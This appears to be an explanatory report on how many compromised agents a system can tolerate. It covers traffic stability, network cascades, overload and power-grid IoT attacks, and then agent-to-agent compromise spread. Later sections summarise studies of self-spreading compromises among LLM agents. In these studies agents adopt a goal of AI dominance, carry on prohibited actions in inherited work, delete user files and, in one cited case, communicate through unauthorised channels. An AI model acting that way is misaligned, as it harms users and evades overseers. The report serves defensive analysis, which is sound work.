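The healthy cars' gain matters at least as much as the attacker's. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.995 cuts the critical fraction by about three-quarters, although the change would be hardly noticeable in any one car.

The same formula gives the share of cars that must damp waves to stabilise an unstable road. If human drivers have a gain of 1.03 and controlled cars a gain of 0.5, about 4% of the cars must be controlled before waves shrink. At 2%, the waves still grow, but more slowly. The gains are invented, but the result is consistent with what happened on the ring, where 4.8% was enough, and in Nashville, where 1–3% was not. *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (2025) found that smoothing increased with the share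 of controlled cars in a simulated line of ten cars.

The calculation covers one frequency at a time. Cars follow very slow changes of speed almost exactly, so their gain approaches one at low frequencies whatever the controller does. An operator should calculate p* over the range of frequencies that occur in practice and use the smallest value.

It also assumes small disturbances. A car cannot go slower than a standstill, so no wave grows forever. A driver who brakes gently for a small change may also brake much harder for a large one, so a line of cars that absorbs every small disturbance can still break down after a large one.

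The formula also applies only to a single lane. On a wider road, drivers can overtake a car that keeps braking, which helps, but each lane change creates a new disturbance for other drivers.

Even in one lane, the threshold p* describes the average over a very long line, and compromised cars may bunch together. With 4% of cars compromised, which is below p*, a typical stretch of 100 cars contains four compromised cars and shrinks a disturbance to 73% of its size. But if the compromised cars are placed at random, about one stretch in twenty contains eight or more, and eight are enough to quadruple a disturbance. An operator who cares about the worst stretch of road needs a lower limit than p*.

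Finally, the formula covers only amplification. The compromised cars in Gunter and colleagues' simulation also created disturbances by braking when nothing had happened. In a string-stable line, each of these disturbances dies away after some distance, so the harm rises roughly in proportion to the number of compromised cars, and there need not be a critical fraction.

### Other feedback systems

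The same reasoning applies where each agent in a chain responds to the one before it. For example, a shop's purchasing agent may order from a wholesaler's agent, which orders from a manufacturer's, and so on. If each agent orders a little extra whenever demand rises, a small change in the shop's sales becomes a large swing in orders at the far end of the chain. The operator can measure an agent's gain by varying its incoming orders slightly, at several speeds, and recording how much its own orders vary. Agents built on language models may ignore a small change and overreact to a larger one, so the test needs changes of several sizes and repeated runs.

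The figure of 4.7% depends on the two gains chosen for the example, so it does not apply to systems with other gains. Multiplying the gains also doesn't work when agents respond to many others at once. An agent that averages ten inputs dilutes a disturbance in one of them, but it may also receive the same disturbance by several routes. The operator then needs a matrix of the gains between all pairs of agents. In the simplest case, where all agents update at the same time and respond in proportion to their inputs, disturbances grow if the matrix has an eigenvalue with absolute value greater than one.

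The closer such a system already runs to instability, the fewer compromised agents it can tolerate, and making it more efficient can push it closer. Smaller stocks, faster reactions and shorter gaps all leave less room to absorb a disturbance. In the cruise-control example, shortening the gap from 2 to 1.5 seconds would fit more cars on the road but lower the critical fraction from about 5% to zero for a compromised gain of 1.5.

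## Failures passed on through a network: removal, overload and thresholds

In a line of cars, each driver responds mainly to the car ahead. Agents in a large deployment usually have several neighbours, so one agent's failure can spread along many routes or none. The way to calculate the spread depends on how the failure affects other agents. They may only lose a link, they may fail once enough of their neighbours have failed, or they may have to take on the failed agent's work.

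### Removing agents from a network

If some agents stop working and their links disappear with them, the others can still coordinate as long as most of them remain in one large cluster. *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, by Cohen, Erez and colleagues, calculates how many nodes a network can lose at random before that cluster breaks up.

The idea is to pick a link at random, follow it to an agent and count that agent's other links. If there is more than one on average, the path keeps branching and reaches a large part of the network. If there is less than one, the path soon ends. Agents with many links turn up more often at the end of a link, so their average degree there is higher than the ordinary mean. It is

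κ = (mean squared degree) / (mean degree)

One of these κ links is the one just followed, which leaves κ − 1. If a random share p of the agents stops, each remaining link still leads somewhere with probability 1 − p, and the average falls to (κ − 1)(1 − p). Setting that to one gives the critical fraction:

p* = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

In a plain random network, every pair of agents has the same chance of being linked. With a mean degree of 4, the mean squared degree is 20, so κ = 5 and p* = 1 − 1/4 = 75%.

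This definition of survival is generous, because with 60% of the agents gone, the largest cluster contains only about a quarter of the original population. An operator who needs at least half of the original agents to stay in contact can lose only about 42%.

Hubs let a network survive more random failures but make it easier to break apart by targeted attack. Suppose a network has 1,000 agents, of which 50 are hubs with 42 links each and 950 have two links each. The mean degree is still 4, but κ is 23, so the network holds together until about 95% of the agents have failed at random. Most random failures hit agents with two links, and the remaining hubs keep the other surviving agents connected. An attacker who targets the hubs first can break the network apart by removing only 49 agents, or about 5%.

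*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, by Albert, Jeong and Barabási, reports this contrast in simulations. They grew networks of 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, and produced hubs by making new nodes tend to link to nodes that already had many links. Removing 5% of the nodes at random did not change the average distance between the rest, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. They repeated the test on maps of the Internet and part of the World Wide Web. The threshold for the Internet under random loss comes from Cohen and colleagues. The figures for the two networks of 1,000 agents follow from the formula and its equivalent for targeted removal.

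| Network | Random removal | Most-linked nodes first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random, mean degree 4 | 75% | 36% |
| 50 hubs and 950 others, mean degree 4 | 95% | 5% |
| Grown network with hubs, mean degree 4 | No clear threshold | 18% |
| Internet | Over 99% | 3% |
| Sample of the Web | No clear threshold | 6.7% |

Albert and colleagues report that a plain random network with a mean degree of 4 breaks up when it loses 28% of its nodes, whether the nodes fail at random or are attacked. That figure cannot be right for random failure, because the remaining nodes would still have 2.9 links each on average, and a plain random network needs an average of only one to keep a large cluster.

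The pattern extends beyond computer networks. According to the review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, food webs collapse after losing about 95% of their species at random, but after losing only about 20% if the best-connected species are removed first. Populations of language-model agents also fail sooner when the compromised agents are hubs, although in that case the failure is a change in convention, not a loss of agents.

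These figures apply only if the surviving agents keep working normally. If the survivors depend on the agents that failed, the threshold can be far lower.

### Failure after enough neighbours have failed

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies agents that change state once a set share of their neighbours (the threshold) has changed, and never change back. Watts meant the model to cover fashions and new technologies as well as power failures. The ten-agent example at the start used the same rule with a threshold of one half.

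With a threshold of 0.18, an agent fails after one neighbour fails if it has five neighbours (20%), but not if it has six (17%). Watts calls an agent vulnerable if a single failed neighbour is enough to bring it down. One failure can spread through a very large network only if the vulnerable agents form a large connected cluster of their own.

The test for this again follows links, but now counts only those that lead on from vulnerable agents. In a plain random network with mean degree z and a threshold of 0.18, the average number of onward links is

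z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3)

A global cascade, one that takes over a large share of the network, is possible when z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3) is above one. P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3) is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean z is 3 or less. A vulnerable agent has at most five links, and weighting agents by how many ways a failure can enter and leave them lowers that limit by two, to 3.

At a mean degree of 4, the probability is 0.433 and the result is 1.73, so a single failure can bring down the network. At a mean degree of 6, the probability is 0.151 and the result is 0.91, so it cannot. The same reasoning gives the chance that one randomly chosen failure sets off a global cascade in a very large network:

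| Mean degree | Average onward links | Chance that one failure becomes global |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.71 | 75% |
| 3 | 1.94 | 87% |
| 4 | 1.73 | 87% |
| 5 | 1.33 | 70% |
| 5.5 | 1.11 | 38% |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0% |

When agents have fewer than about one link each on average, the network is in pieces and failures cannot travel across it. Adding links joins the pieces, so failures can spread. As more links are added, each agent depends less on any one neighbour, so fewer agents fail when one neighbour does. At an average of six links, about 45% of agents would still fail if one neighbour did, but failures do not spread widely because too many of those agents' links lead to agents that can withstand a single failure.

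A network just inside the upper limit is hard to tell from a safe one because nearly every failure stops after a few steps, and only a rare one reaches the whole system. Watts simulated a network of 1,000 nodes with a mean degree of 6.14, slightly above the limit for an infinite network. Only one of 1,000 trials produced a global cascade, and it reached the entire system. An operator who ran 100 such trials would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no global cascade.

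Networks beyond the limit have a critical fraction in the usual sense, because several simultaneous failures can start a network-wide cascade even when a single failure cannot. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) tested this in networks of 4,500 nodes with a mean degree of 11.5, where a node with up to four neighbours fails when one of them does. About 215 random failures, or 4.8% of the nodes, caused such a cascade in roughly one run in five. The number of initial failures typically had to rise by no more than 10%, here about 20 nodes, to go from too few for a cascade to sufficient. A gradual rise in the number of failed agents would therefore give an operator of such a system little warning.

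Watts found that giving agents different thresholds makes cascades possible in more networks, because some agents then fail easily while still having many links. Giving agents very different numbers of links makes a network less vulnerable to a random failure, because the agents that fail most easily have few links to spread it. A failure that starts at a hub is still more dangerous than an average one, especially in a sparse network. In a dense network, where the number of links varies less between agents, a failure is much more likely to start at an ordinary agent because there are so many of them.

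These results are for randomly wired networks. Agent deployments often consist of teams, and an average over the whole system can hide a weak team. *Cascades on Networks with Functional Structure* (2025) simulated networks of a million nodes made of parts that differ in how easily failures spread. In some networks, a cascade from a single node could end at one of two sizes, depending on where it started, and the standard calculation gave only the larger one. An operator with distinct teams should therefore simulate failures that start in each team.

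### Overload

An agent can also fail because it inherits too much work. In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, Motter and Lai modelled a network in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path. A node's load L is the number of these paths that pass through it, and its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L

where α is its spare capacity. If a node fails, its traffic moves to the next-shortest paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails as well, which moves the traffic again, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

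In networks of about 5,000 nodes with hubs and 20% spare capacity, removing one of the busiest nodes shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, the largest cluster shrank by more than 20%. Removing a random node usually did little, because most nodes carry little traffic. When every node had exactly three links, there was no cascade even with only 5% spare capacity, because the lost node's traffic was modest and could take many other routes.

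The busiest node does not always have the most links. In the ten-agent network used earlier, agent G has two links and H has three. But G lies on the path between 18 pairs of agents, while H lies on the path between only 14, because G connects H's group to everyone else. The busiest node and the node with the most links also differed in Motter and Lai's test on a map of the western United States power grid. Removing the node with the highest load cut the largest cluster to less than half, even with 100% spare capacity, but removing the node with the most links set off no large cascade.

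The model exaggerates the effect of overload, since a node that is 1% over its capacity fails completely and permanently. Many computer systems slow down or turn some work away instead. The model also sends all traffic along the shortest path, even when other routes are free.

For agents that share work, a simpler calculation is often enough. Suppose they all carry the same load and the survivors divide the work of those that fail equally. If a share f fails, each survivor's load grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). This exceeds its capacity once f is above

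f* = α / (1 + α)

With 20% spare capacity, the pool can lose about 17% of its agents. With 5% it can lose less than 5%, and with 100% it can lose half.

The way agents hand over their work can matter more than the amount of spare capacity. If each agent has three fixed partners and a failed agent's work goes only to them, each partner's load rises by a third. With 20% spare capacity, all three fail. They then pass on even more work to fewer working partners, and the failure spreads to every agent connected to the first. One failure in a pool of 1,000 agents is enough to cause this, although the same pool could lose about 166 agents without overload if the work were shared among all the remaining ones.

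### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need a communication network to control them, and the communication network needs electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, using two random networks of equal size. Each node is paired at random with one node in the other network, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the large cluster of its own network.

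Removing some nodes from the first network stops their partners in the second. This cuts off more nodes in the second network, which stops their partners in the first, and so on. Two plain random networks with mean degree z survive only if the share of nodes left after the initial removal is at least 2.4554/z. At a mean degree of 4 that is 61%, so the critical fraction is 39%, compared with 75% for a single network.

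The model's equations also give the share of nodes that still work after different initial losses:

| Nodes removed at random | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |

A single network shrinks smoothly to nothing as losses approach 75%. The interdependent pair still has nearly a third of its nodes working just before the threshold and none just after it. The 2020 review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* also describes gradual decline in isolated networks and sudden collapse in coupled ones.

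Hubs no longer protect against random failure when two networks depend on each other. A hub in one network may depend on a partner in the other that has only one or two links. Such a partner is easily cut off, and the hub then fails with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same mean degree, interdependent networks with hubs collapsed after fewer random losses than those without hubs.

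Strict one-to-one dependence is an extreme case. A node that has a backup partner, or can run for some time without one, stops the failure from spreading through it. An operator should therefore look for components that depend on each other, such as agents that maintain the servers they run on.

### Hijacked appliances and the power grid

Each line in a power grid has limited capacity. When one fails, its current immediately shifts to other lines and may overload them. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about how many hijacked household appliances it would take to cause a blackout.

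In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker who controls many high-power internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switches them on together. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak, a 1% rise in demand caused 263 lines to fail and cut off 86% of demand. To produce that rise, the attacker would need about 210,000 air conditioners, equal to 1.5% of the number of Polish households.

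In a model of the 2004 grid, the same 1% rise in demand disabled one line and left nobody without power. A 10% rise disabled 11 lines and cut off 46% of demand. Soltan and colleagues suggest that the 2008 grid did worse partly because more of its lines were already heavily loaded.

A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the test on a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points and modelled its protective equipment in detail. They found much smaller effects:

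| Sudden rise in demand | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% of demand lost (Poland 2008), none lost (Poland 2004) | No effect on lines or customers |
| 10% | 46% of demand lost (Poland 2004) | 5% of demand cut off deliberately, no cascade |
| 30% | All generators shut down (a model with nine connection points) | Up to 25% of demand cut off deliberately, and parts of the grid drift apart in frequency |

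Most of the difference comes from load shedding. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current falls, and generators disconnect themselves if it falls too far. To prevent this, automatic equipment first cuts off selected customers, sparing hospitals and other critical users. Huang and colleagues tested this in the small nine-point model that Soltan's team had used. A 15% rise in demand shut down every generator without load shedding, but with it the grid cut off 15% of demand and stabilised with every generator running. Motter, in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, found a similar benefit in the abstract overload model, where shutting down selected nodes right after the first failure greatly reduced the cascade.

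The two studies also treat overloaded lines differently. Soltan and colleagues removed a line once its load exceeded its rating. In Huang and colleagues' model, the protective relay begins to act only at twice the rated current, and the delay before it disconnects the line depends on the size of the overload. Neither approach is quite realistic. Operators may use an overloaded line in an emergency, but the line heats up and sags, and can then touch a tree and fail.

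Huang and colleagues also doubt that the 2008 Polish model represents a grid that meets the usual safety rule, which requires that a grid can lose any single component, including its largest generator, without cutting off customers. A grid that can absorb such a loss should also absorb a 1% rise in demand, provided the rise is spread evenly. Operators in Texas, for example, keep about 2,700 megawatts in reserve, nearly four times what a 1% rise at peak demand would require.

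Their reassuring result assumes that the hijacked appliances are spread evenly and that all the protective equipment works, but past blackouts have happened because some of it was wrongly configured. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022), which shares an author with the 2019 reply, dropped the assumption of even spread. In its model of the New England grid with protection included, evenly spread attacks rarely caused a blackout, but attacks concentrated in a few neighbouring areas succeeded far more often. Load shedding cuts demand across the whole grid, so it does not fix a severe local shortage. Only five or six of the 9,139 possible combinations of three areas gave a good chance of success, so an attacker who chose areas at random would almost certainly fail.

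Work from 2025 has not settled the dispute. *Graph-based Impact Analysis of Cyber-Attacks on Behind-the-Meter Infrastructure* (2025) modelled an attacker who controls one manufacturer's home energy devices. The load on local transformers changed by at most 0.18 megawatts, and the grid did not reach a dangerous state. But the paper studied local distribution networks, using grid models known to be robust. In *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks*, Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025) call attacks that respond to live grid frequency a notable threat. They add that frequency control and load shedding rely on a communication network. If that network fails during an attack, the protection behind the reassuring 2019 results may fail too. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this kind of dependence.

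On this evidence, a 1% attack is unlikely to black out a well-run grid if the appliances are spread evenly. No single percentage applies to every grid, because the result depends on spare capacity at the time, where the appliances are and whether the protection works. Spare capacity also costs money: Route Fifty (2019) reported that planning algorithms made a model of the New England grid able to withstand a 9% rise in demand, but increased operating costs by about 6%.

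### Shared tools, queues, retries and delegated tasks in agent deployments

There is much less evidence from agents themselves. The flooded job queues in Anthropic's experiment and the robotaxis waiting for remote staff in San Francisco are both cases of overload in a shared service, but neither shows how many compromised agents it would take to cause an overload, so for now that number has to be calculated.

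A shared tool, such as a search service or a database, is the busy node in Motter and Lai's sense. Suppose each agent normally sends it one request a minute, it has spare capacity α, and each compromised agent sends m requests a minute. The tool is overloaded once the compromised share exceeds

p* = α / (m − 1)

With 1,000 agents, 20% spare capacity and 50 requests a minute from each compromised agent, p* is about 0.4%, so five agents are enough. If each compromised agent can send only two requests a minute, p* is 20%.

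Retries make a small overload worse. In the example with five compromised agents, 1,245 requests arrive each minute and the tool can handle 1,200, so about 4% fail. If agents try each failed request up to three more times, the extra attempts compete with new requests, so more requests fail and are retried. The system settles at about 2,130 attempts a minute, of which 44% fail. The tool still completes 1,200 requests a minute if rejecting a request takes no work. If a rejection takes a tenth of the work of a completed request, the tool completes only about 1,000.

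Queues delay the problem and can hide it. If a queue has room for 4,500 requests and the overload adds 45 a minute, the queue takes 100 minutes to fill. Agents may give up on a request and send it again before the tool reaches it, so the tool spends part of its time on answers that nobody needs any more. The operator should therefore measure waiting time as well as the number of failed requests.

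Delegated tasks resemble the Watts model. An agent that divides a job among five others is vulnerable if it needs all five results, because one failure stops it, but not if it can finish with four. The links in delegation run one way, from the agent doing the work to the agent waiting for it, so the operator should count only the agents that each agent depends on.

In some delegation systems, task failures rise without a sharp threshold as more agents fail. Suppose a task starts with one agent, which delegates to four others, each of which delegates to four more. All 21 agents must succeed. If a random 1% of agents always fail, about 19% of such tasks fail. If 5% of agents fail, about 66% of tasks do. Half the tasks fail when only about 3% of agents do, even though no agent has infected or overloaded another.

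## Compromise that spreads from agent to agent

Some compromises spread by turning other agents against their operators, and each newly compromised agent can then compromise more. A failed or overloaded agent can stop others from working, but it does not compromise them. When a compromise spreads, the share of agents compromised at the start has little effect on the outcome, which depends mainly on the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises.

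### Why the starting fraction matters so little

In the simplest case, a compromised agent contacts c other agents before someone cleans it up, and each contact converts the other agent with probability p. The reproduction number is then

R = c × p

A compromise spreads if R, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises, is above one. If each contact succeeds with probability p, this requires more than 1/p contacts per compromised agent, which is how *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) states the rule. At a success rate of 50%, that means more than two contacts, and at 10%, more than ten. The count includes every contact made while the agent stays compromised, so slower cleanup raises R, as does a more persuasive attack.

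If a share s of a large population starts out compromised, contacts are random and no agent falls twice, the share z that is eventually compromised satisfies

1 − z = (1 − s) × e^(−Rz)

The left side is the share of agents that escape, meaning they start uncompromised and are never converted.

| Reproduction number | Start at 0.1% | Start at 1% | Start at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
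| 0.9 | 1% | 7% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 59% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 83% |

When R is 2, a hundredfold increase in the fraction of agents compromised at the start raises the final fraction by only three percentage points. A few compromised agents can still do a lot of damage when R is just below 1, because each starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − R) agents in total, or ten when R is 0.9.

When R is above one, there is no critical fraction in the usual sense, because a single compromised agent can be enough to start a large outbreak. It may still fail to start one if its first few contacts all fail. If R is 1.5 and conversions happen independently, one compromised agent fails to start a large outbreak about 42% of the time, but ten fail only about once in 6,000 times. These odds depend on the number of starting agents and are the same whether the ten belong to a population of a thousand or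 a million.

Large populations may also produce the first compromised agent on their own. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) distinguish how often an agent goes wrong unprompted from how easily other agents follow it. If one decision in a million goes wrong and the agents make a million decisions a day, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure each day. In *Critical Mass*, Jenkins defines a reproduction number for compromise that spreads through networks of trust, and derives conditions under which one compromised agent causes system-wide failure.

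### Hubs lower the threshold

Agents rarely all have the same number of contacts, so the threshold depends, as it did for random failures, on κ, the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree. Suppose a compromise crosses any given link with probability T before someone cleans up the agent. It can spread if T × κ is above one, or

T > ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ the mean squared degree. This is the usual approximation for agents that can fall again after cleanup. If they become immune instead, the link that brought the compromise is of no further use to it, and the threshold rises slightly to 1/(κ − 1).

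Three networks of 1,000 agents, all with a mean degree of 4, have very different thresholds:

| Network | Mean squared degree | Epidemic threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random | 20 | 20% |
| 50 hubs with 42 links, the rest with 2 | 92 | 4.3% |
| 10 hubs with 202 links, the rest with 2 | 412 | 1.0% |

A compromise that crosses one link in ten dies out in the first network and spreads in the other two. If the largest hubs keep growing with the network, the mean squared degree can grow without limit while the mean degree hardly changes, and the threshold tends to zero. Any real network has a largest hub, so its threshold is above zero, but it may be too low to prevent many compromises from spreading.

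Even with a low threshold, a compromise may not reach most agents. In the network with 50 hubs, a compromise that crosses 10% of links and leaves agents immune afterwards can reach about 87% of the hubs but only 9% of the other agents, or 13% of all agents. That outbreak is still serious if the hubs are coordinators.

The formula also assumes that hubs use all their links. If an agent has 200 links but reads only five messages before someone cleans it up, it has five chances to become compromised, not 200. Operators should therefore count the messages and documents that agents actually read, because a list of permitted connections can greatly overstate how many contacts they have.

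### Two groups that keep a compromise going

An average over the whole population of agents can hide a route by which compromise spreads between two groups. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example in a scenario called "Order 66", named after the *Star Wars* command that turns a trusted army against its leaders. In this scenario, one group of networked agents can write messages and shared files, and a second, more isolated group still reads some of what the first produces.

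| One compromised agent in this group | New networked agents compromised | New isolated agents compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within its own group, each type has a reproduction number below one. If the groups were separate, 100 compromised networked agents would convert 75 others, those 75 would convert 56, and those 56 would convert 42, until the compromise died out. When the groups are connected, the first 100 convert 75 networked and 40 isolated agents, or 115 in all. The next two generations have about 126 and 138 members. Growth settles at 9% per generation because the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is 1.092.

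The extra growth comes from compromise that spreads to the isolated group and back. On average, one networked agent converts 0.40 isolated agents. Each of those starts a chain of 1/(1 − 0.45), or 1.82, isolated agents, including itself, and each agent in the chain converts 0.55 networked agents. This indirect route therefore adds 0.40 × 1.82 × 0.55 = 0.40 networked agents to the 0.75 converted directly. The total is 1.15, which is above one.

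If a and d are the two within-group numbers, both below one, and b and c are the numbers for spread between the groups, the compromise grows when

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here 0.22 is greater than 0.1375. Reducing the networked group's spread to the isolated group from 0.40 to below 0.25 would stop the growth even if nothing else changed. In Matsuoka's second example, controls on messages, imports and stored state lower all four numbers, which reduces the eigenvalue to 0.381.

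The numbers in both matrices are invented, so they are not evidence of how common such a loop is. But the inequality holds for any two groups, and an operator who tests each team separately will not detect the problem.

### From demonstrations to measured outbreaks

The first demonstrations date from 2024. In Agent Smith, as Wu and colleagues summarise it, a single malicious image in one agent's memory spread through a simulated population as the agents met in pairs. Prompt Infection showed the same kind of spread with text. In 2026 researchers turned to studying how often agents adopt a compromise, how far it spreads and what stops it.

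Wu and colleagues measured a single step of this spread, from one agent to another. Their work followed a report by OpenAI that its models had communicated through unauthorised channels during a security evaluation. The researchers built 20 simulated workplace tasks, each with a prohibited action that the software could record. They gave an agent either the normal task, a direct request for the prohibited action, or half-finished work in which another agent was about to take that action.

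In four model set-ups, agents took the prohibited action in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of tasks with inherited work. The rate with inherited work was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than with a direct request. Agents may therefore often continue harmful work that they would rarely start themselves.

Each set-up ran each task once per condition, so a rate of 5% means one task out of 20, and a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%. The experiment also did not test whether the second agent would pass the unsafe work to a third. It therefore estimates how easily one agent is compromised in a deliberately unfavourable situation, but does not provide a reproduction number. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown an autonomous cascade.

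Papadopoulos and colleagues studied how ideas pass from agent to agent over several steps. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to pass it on. In one experiment, six agents, one of them compromised from the start, shared a coding project. A goal of AI dominance over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless goals, such as whale welfare, spread more easily. When the compromised agent could message only one other agent, which then had to pass the idea on, few of the remaining agents adopted it.

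The second experiment linked agents in a chain. Two agents exchanged messages, and afterwards each kept only its files. A newly compromised agent then met a fresh one. Some of the ideas called for an action, from saving an advertisement in a text file on the agent's own computer to deleting a user's files. The success rate of these ideas fell slightly at the second step and then stayed nearly constant.

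Converts spread the idea more successfully if they had stored it in their standing instructions. The 88% that did so passed it on in 55% of their meetings, while the rest passed it on in 17%. The average across all converts is about 50%, so slightly more than two meetings per convert would be enough for the idea to spread.

That figure applies only to conditions that favour spread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the ideas on even when it started with one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model is not always more resistant. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the idea on, and a short warning in their instructions made agents almost immune. Broad ideologies also tended to change as they spread. In some chains, the instruction to spread the idea survived after the original goal had faded, so a high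 reproduction number does not always mean that the intended harm is spreading.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then built a small copy of Moltbook, the social platform for agents. Ideas that relied on persuasion alone failed to spread on the copy, partly because unrelated posts diluted them and partly because the agents trusted posts less than direct messages. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to spread ideas but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

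### Spread through shared documents

A compromise can spread between agents that never talk to one another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that each served one person and had a private memory. The assistants were connected only through documents that people asked them to read and write, which other people's assistants later read. The researchers tested four models in 36 networks of 3 to 12 assistants, each starting with one malicious document. They also ran each model once in three networks of 30 assistants with three such documents.

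| Model | Assistants reached, small networks | Small-network runs with a chain of four or more | Assistants reached, large networks | Early R | Later R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The reproduction numbers come from the large networks, with separate figures for assistants compromised in the first 15 time steps and those compromised in steps 16 to 30. For all four models, the number was above one in the first period and below one in the second.

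This slowdown is only partly reassuring, because a reproduction number falls both when assistants resist and when few uncompromised ones are left. Across the 12 large runs, 318 of 360 assistants were compromised. Of the remaining 42 assistants, 25 never read a document that the researchers had identified as compromised. The other 17 read at least one and resisted, and 15 of those ran GPT-5.6 Luna. For the other three models, the outbreak slowed mostly because it had already reached almost every assistant it could.

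The outbreaks grew linearly rather than exponentially, by about one assistant every two time steps. Most assistants that read a compromised document adopted the attacker's goal, from 69% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18–55% of the documents that clean assistants read were compromised, depending on the model. How often people exchanged documents therefore limited how fast the compromise spread.

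A few assistants did most of the spreading. More than half of the compromised assistants converted nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the conversions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. One document kept converting readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of that run's 30 conversions. Cleaning an assistant's memory does not remove such a document, and the assistant may be compromised again when it reads the next one.

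Uneven spreading also makes large outbreaks less likely to start. A standard branching calculation, using the average early R of 1.66 and the unevenness measured in these runs, gives one compromised assistant about a 36% chance of starting a large outbreak. If all assistants were equally likely to spread the compromise, the chance would be about 67%.

These reproduction numbers are rough because each rests on 19 to 30 early conversions, and the researchers inferred who had converted whom from the order of events. One Kimi-K2.6 assistant converted 19 others, and without it that model's early reproduction number would fall from 2.1 to about 1.4. The researchers also designed the large networks so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach everyone too easily. The networks are therefore useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often outbreaks would occur in real networks.

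The main experiments also let compromised assistants contact an outside server run by the attacker. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without access to that server, the compromise reached 21% of assistants and spread to a second assistant in only 30% of runs.

### A projection for 40,000 agents

The most alarming figures come from *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested a self-spreading compromise on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that had more than 40,000 active installations. A trial succeeded only if the target agent kept the compromise, carried out a harmful action after a restart and passed the compromise on. Over 2,250 isolated trials with five models, 63% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5.

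The researchers then projected these rates onto a model of 40,000 agents. In each cycle, every agent meets five others and operators clean up 5% of the compromised agents. The compromised share settles at 95–97% at all five success rates. At the highest rate, it gets close to that level in seven or eight cycles.

The amount of cleanup needed to prevent this follows from the same assumptions. With five contacts and a 40% success rate, each compromised agent converts two others per cycle early in the outbreak. One becomes three, so the number of compromised agents triples. If operators clean up a share γ of them in each cycle, the number changes by a factor of

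3 × (1 − γ)

This is below one only if γ is above two-thirds. At the 84% success rate, each compromised agent converts 4.2 others, so operators would have to clean up more than 81% of compromised agents per cycle. Cleaning up half is not enough in either case, and Zhang and colleagues project that it would leave between 37% and 58% of agents compromised.

Even a cleanup rate of two-thirds is enough only if cleanup can also catch agents in the same cycle in which they are compromised. If every compromised agent first completes a full cycle of contacts, it converts two others before it can be removed, and no rate of cleanup afterwards can stop the early growth.

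### Why projections run ahead of measurements

A projection of 95% can be consistent with an outbreak that stalls, because the projection leaves out most of what slows an outbreak.

It uses a fixed success rate. A rate of 40% could mean that every agent gives in to 40% of attempts, or that 40% of agents always give in and the rest never do. In the first case, repeated contact eventually compromises nearly every agent. In the second, the compromise cannot spread to more than 40% of them.

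In Zhang and colleagues' trials, retries raised the attack's success rate, but by less than they would have if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. With the model GLM-5, the first attempt succeeded 48% of the time. Three attempts succeeded 56% of the time, compared with the 86% expected if they were independent. With Kimi-K2.5, the rate rose from 22% to 40%, compared with an expected 53%. An agent that refuses once is evidently more likely than average to refuse again, at least when the attack arrives by the same route.

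Agents in real populations also run on a mixture of models. If only a fifth of the 40,000 agents ran a model with an 84% success rate and the rest were immune, the same calculation would give a compromised share of about 18% instead of 97%.

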